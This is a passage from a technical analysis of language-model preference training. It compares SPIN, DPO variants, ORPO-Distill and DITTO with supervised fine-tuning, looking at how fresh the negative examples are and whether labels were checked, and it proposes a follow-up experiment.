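Zephyr, which comes from the same SFT stage as SPIN's starting model, gained more than twice as much from other models' pairs as from its own in the first round. After that round, it gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and 3.0 from other models' pairs. Phi-2 got worse with its own pairs in both cases. Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training, in which a policy first needs varied answers from elsewhere to learn what the judge prefers and only later benefits from ranking its own.

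The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the preferred and rejected answers changed source together. Only the off-policy pairs gave Zephyr preferred answers from stronger models, so the results could reflect only the quality of the preferred answers. A third version that paired other models' preferred answers with the policy's own rejected ones would have made the results more informative about SPIN.

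### Putting the results together

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments are sorted by whether the preferred answers were new to the policy, whether the negatives were refreshed, and whether anybody checked the labels. The table includes only experiments with negatives from the policy and an SFT run on the same or nearly the same preferred answers.

| Experiment | New preferred answers? | Refreshed negatives? | Checked labels? | Result against SFT |
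|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers, DPO | Yes | No | No | Much worse |
| Pan and colleagues' online DPO | Yes | Yes, by definition | No | Nearly equal |
| SPIN, five-round re-run | No | Every round | No | Equal |
| SPIN, original run | No | Every round, half of them old | No | Better than one more epoch |
| *ORPO-Distill*, best version | Yes | Half of them | Yes | Better |

The first two rows differ as the calculation suggests. A strong teacher's answers differ from the policy's in many ways, so $p - q$ is large, and much of it is style. SFT and training with fresh negatives stop moving the policy toward that style as the policy adopts it. The DPO runs on GPT-4 Turbo's answers reused the same negatives for 18 epochs, so only the shrinking weights limited the overshoot. Those runs also used a different policy and different data, so this explanation remains a guess.

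In SPIN, the policy has already trained on the preferred answers, so its own responses differ little from them and more SFT would add little. Stale negatives can enlarge the remaining difference. A SPIN round may help or hurt depending on what that difference is, which could explain why SPIN beat extra SFT in one study and only tied with it in another.

Checking the policy's answers adds information that the preferred answers don't contain. The wrong answers it picks out aren't a random sample of what the policy writes, so step 2 of the theorem doesn't apply and their gradients don't cancel. If the policy is right 60% of the time and only its wrong answers become negatives, $q$ contains no right answers, and every step pushes the policy away from its errors. *ORPO-Distill* fits this, though its loss also contains a full SFT term. Tajwar and colleagues also had this kind of extra information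 when they found that pushing down bad answers helped, because their reward model scored every on-policy sample.

DITTO is the main result that doesn't fit. No checker added information to its labels, yet it beat SFT by a wide margin, even when its negatives came only from the latest policies. With seven training texts, the KL term may matter much more than the theorem's small coefficient suggests, because nothing stops SFT from memorizing them. DITTO's performance fell most when its reference model changed along with the policy, which also suggests that the KL term matters.

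None of these studies varies only the source of the negatives on a policy with more than 8 billion parameters. A developer could test the theory's prediction on a small policy by using SPIN's dataset and starting model but refreshing the negatives at every step instead of every round. If SPIN differs from SFT only because its negatives are stale, the late decline should disappear, and so should any lead over a well-tuned SFT run. If the lead remains, the policy's own negatives have an effect that the theorem doesn't account for.
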